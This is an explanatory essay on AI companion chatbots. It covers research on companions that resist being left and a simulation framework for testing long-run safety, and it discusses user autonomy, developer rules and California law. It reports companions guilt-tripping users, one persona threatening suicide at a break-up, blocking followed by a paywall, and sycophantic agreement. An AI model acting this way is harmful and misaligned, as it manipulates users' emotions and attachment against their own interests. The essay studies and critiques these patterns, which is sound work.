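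Nobody has compared all four kinds of reply over time. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included the first three, so the most useful next step would be to repeat it for longer and add a warm but independent version. Researchers would also need to record how many people quit each version, since a companion can't help people who stop using it, and most participants who tried the first three preferred the sycophantic one.

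### Companions that resist endings

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe companions that make leaving difficult. The paper appears to draw on the same 16 young adults as their study of how romances with AI develop, so it adds detail rather than independent evidence. The woman who had spent a summer texting a Replika decided to delete it after her exam, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. When she logged back in for the study several years later, it told her it had missed her.

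The worst case involved a possessive character on Character.AI. When its user tried to break up with it, the character begged her to stay and said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but it frightened her so much that she is scared to try another relationship with an AI.

Other companions kept users engaged in milder ways. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He began asking what was worrying it. Another user's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages for the day making up with it, and then had to pay to continue.

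Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to make them act in the product's interest instead of their own. They conclude that companies design companions to make it hard for users to leave. The paywall fits that description well, but conversations alone can't show what a company intended. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character with a mental illness. The one that expressed fear that its user would leave was running on ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. *Harmful Traits* points out that language models can pick up jealousy and neediness from the fiction and online posts in their training data. A company could remove a paywall in an afternoon, but it would have to retrain and test a model to remove this kind of behaviour.

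Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond these 16 people. *Harmful Traits* cites an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that popular companion apps commonly responded to a goodbye by appealing to guilt, hinting that the user would miss something, or implying that they couldn't leave without permission.

A companion can be hard to leave even if it never objects to the user leaving. *Harmful Traits* quotes a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and worried about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped. The paper argues that AI companions lack the natural endpoints of human relationships. As one remedy, it suggests that a companion could become more independent over time or reach the end of its story, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets did by growing up, finding a partner and moving away.

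A companion that ended the relationship on a schedule could hurt people badly, as the users who mourned GPT-4o showed, and *Harmful Traits* acknowledges that endings between people often cause profound suffering too. It seems safer to let the user decide when to end it and to make leaving easy. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. A companion could accept the first goodbye, not claim to be hurt, and send no messages afterwards unless the user had asked for them. If a goodbye sounds like a plan for suicide, however, the companion should keep talking and direct the user to help.

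This advice would be fairly easy to test. A company could randomly vary how its companion answers people who say they are leaving for good, then ask them a month later whether they left and whether they were glad of their decision. The second question matters because measuring only how many people stayed would favour a companion that begs them to stay.

### Testing long-run behaviour before release

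A developer can have one AI model play the user while another grades the companion, since it can't follow real users for months before every release. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* and called it TSJ after its three parts, Theater, Stage and Judge.

Theater supplies a new situation each day and memories of earlier ones. Stage plays the user. It keeps scores between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety or craving for attachment, and turns them into an inner monologue that guides what the user types. After each day's chat, which lasts at most seven exchanges, a model decides how the conversation would have changed each score:

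new score = old score + change, where the change is at most 0.2 in either direction

Judge grades the companion's conduct each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If it gives a 0 or 1, it also looks for the earlier reply that started the problem. For example, a companion that goes along with a child's hostile remark on the second day might say nothing obviously harmful until the fifth.

Shen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 432 trials of 30 simulated days each. The simulated users were aged 3 to 29 and had low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability. To check Judge's scores, three experts graded 100 episodes without seeing how Judge had scored them. Their grades agreed well with Judge's (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

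Of the 24 average scores, the two lowest were for users aged 19 to 29. Models scored 1.92 out of 4 for supporting these users' autonomy and 2.06 for helping them connect with other people. All six models scored low on the second measure even when the user was not especially vulnerable. Models did much better at handling sensitive data and preventing harm to others, where the rules are more explicit.

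All six models were worse at keeping appropriate limits on intimacy with moderately vulnerable teenagers than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that gradual probing does not. A test that used only users in crisis would miss this weakness, as well as people like the woman with the sister.

The study's main claim is that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 exchanges. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its first-day score. This share starts at 100% by definition, and by the thirtieth day it had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model.

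A companion that never got worse could produce much the same result. If a companion scored 2 or 4 each day with equal probability, half of its trials would start with a 4, and almost all of these would soon average below 4. The other half would start with a 2 and could never average below it. The share would therefore drop from 100% to about 50% through chance alone. The 20-day figure has a similar weakness, because the researchers measured how much decline remained before the thirtieth day, which must shrink to zero as that day approaches. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would better show whether companions deteriorate, and a longer simulation would show whether 20 days is enough.

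Simulation still has a major advantage over real conversations because the developer knows what actually happened. The developer could write two versions of the story, one in which the sister is unkind and one in which the user is. The user would make the same complaints in both, but mention enough detail for the companion to tell them apart. If the companion gave the same opinion in both, it would be following the user instead of the facts. The developer could run this test over months of simulated time with the persona set to "always on my side".

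For that to work, simulated users have to behave like people, and current ones often don't. *ARGUS* (2026), which studies simulated users of AI systems that carry out tasks, warns that they can reveal information too early or invent details, which makes the AI look more successful than it is. A real user might take weeks to admit that she started the quarrel. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by limiting how deeply a simulated user may open up at each point. One of its AI judges also rates whether the user reads like a real person typing, and marks down long messages.

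Long simulations also have to stay consistent. If the simulated user's sister apologises on day 12, the user should still know about it on day 40. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *E2Sim*, address this by modelling the user's changing goals together with a shared environment, and report a 60-day simulation. Developers can also check realism against real conversations, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) does for six simulators, using 351 real sessions.

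Even a realistic simulation could not show whether a companion changes what people value. If a simulated user grows more dependent over 30 days, it is because a model predicted that such conversations would make a person more dependent. The result therefore rests on the model's assumptions about people, which are what needs testing. Shen and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users represent the population, and they present TSJ as a way to probe for risks that it would be wrong to provoke in real children. There is good reason to hold back a companion that fails such a test, but a pass justifies only moving on to a careful trial with volunteers.

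### Who decides?

The warm but independent reply gives the woman something other than what she asked for. She is an adult, she chose "always on my side", and nobody stops adults from reading only newspapers they agree with or choosing friends who flatter them. A developer that overrides her assumes it knows better than she does how to deal with her own family. Limits that suit the most vulnerable users would also apply to millions of others. They might not protect anyone, because users who dislike a change often move their companion to another company's model, which may have weaker safeguards.

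People who want limits that users can't turn off reply that a user's settings don't express everything she wants. *Harmful Traits* gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to stop smoking. It calls this serving first-order agency at the expense of second-order agency, which concerns the desires people want to have. The woman may want agreement tonight but also want to remain able to take criticism from her husband.

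Her continued satisfaction is weak evidence that she chose well, because the companion may have influenced what satisfies her. Her sister, who may lose her over this, had no say in the settings.

The argument about second-order desires can justify too much, because a developer could attribute any desire to its users. The obvious safeguard is to ask them. Nobody appears to have tried this, but every few months, at a calm moment, a companion could show its user some of its past replies alongside more independent ones and ask which kind she wants from now on. Her answer would be better informed than her original choice, and closer to the reflective endorsement that makes a changed preference less worrying.

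A workable division would let users control a companion's manner and how often it volunteers an opinion, but not what it presents as true. The woman could ask it to be affectionate, to swear about her sister's driving, or just to listen. She could also ask for a story in which a wicked sister gets what she deserves, as long as they both treat it as fiction. But she could not make it say, as its honest view, that her sister has never cared. No setting should allow a companion to threaten self-harm when a user leaves. This division overrides some users' wishes, but they lose very little, because a companion can support someone without agreeing that everyone else is wrong.

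Developers' published rules also allow some behaviour to be customised and set limits on the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, ranks those rules by who may change them. In October 2025 the company added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the AI, which neither developers nor users can override. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 allows businesses to give Claude a different persona, but Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under the same document, people may rely on Claude for emotional support, but Claude should help them find other support as well. These documents bind only the companies that wrote them, so a companion app that runs on another company's model may follow different rules.

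The law sets narrower limits, and neither of California's two laws on companion chatbots restricts how far a companion may agree with an adult. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Operators must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 243 also set duties towards users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026), which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those duties with broader ones. From July 2027, operators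 must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion, and must submit to independent audits. The new law also limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.
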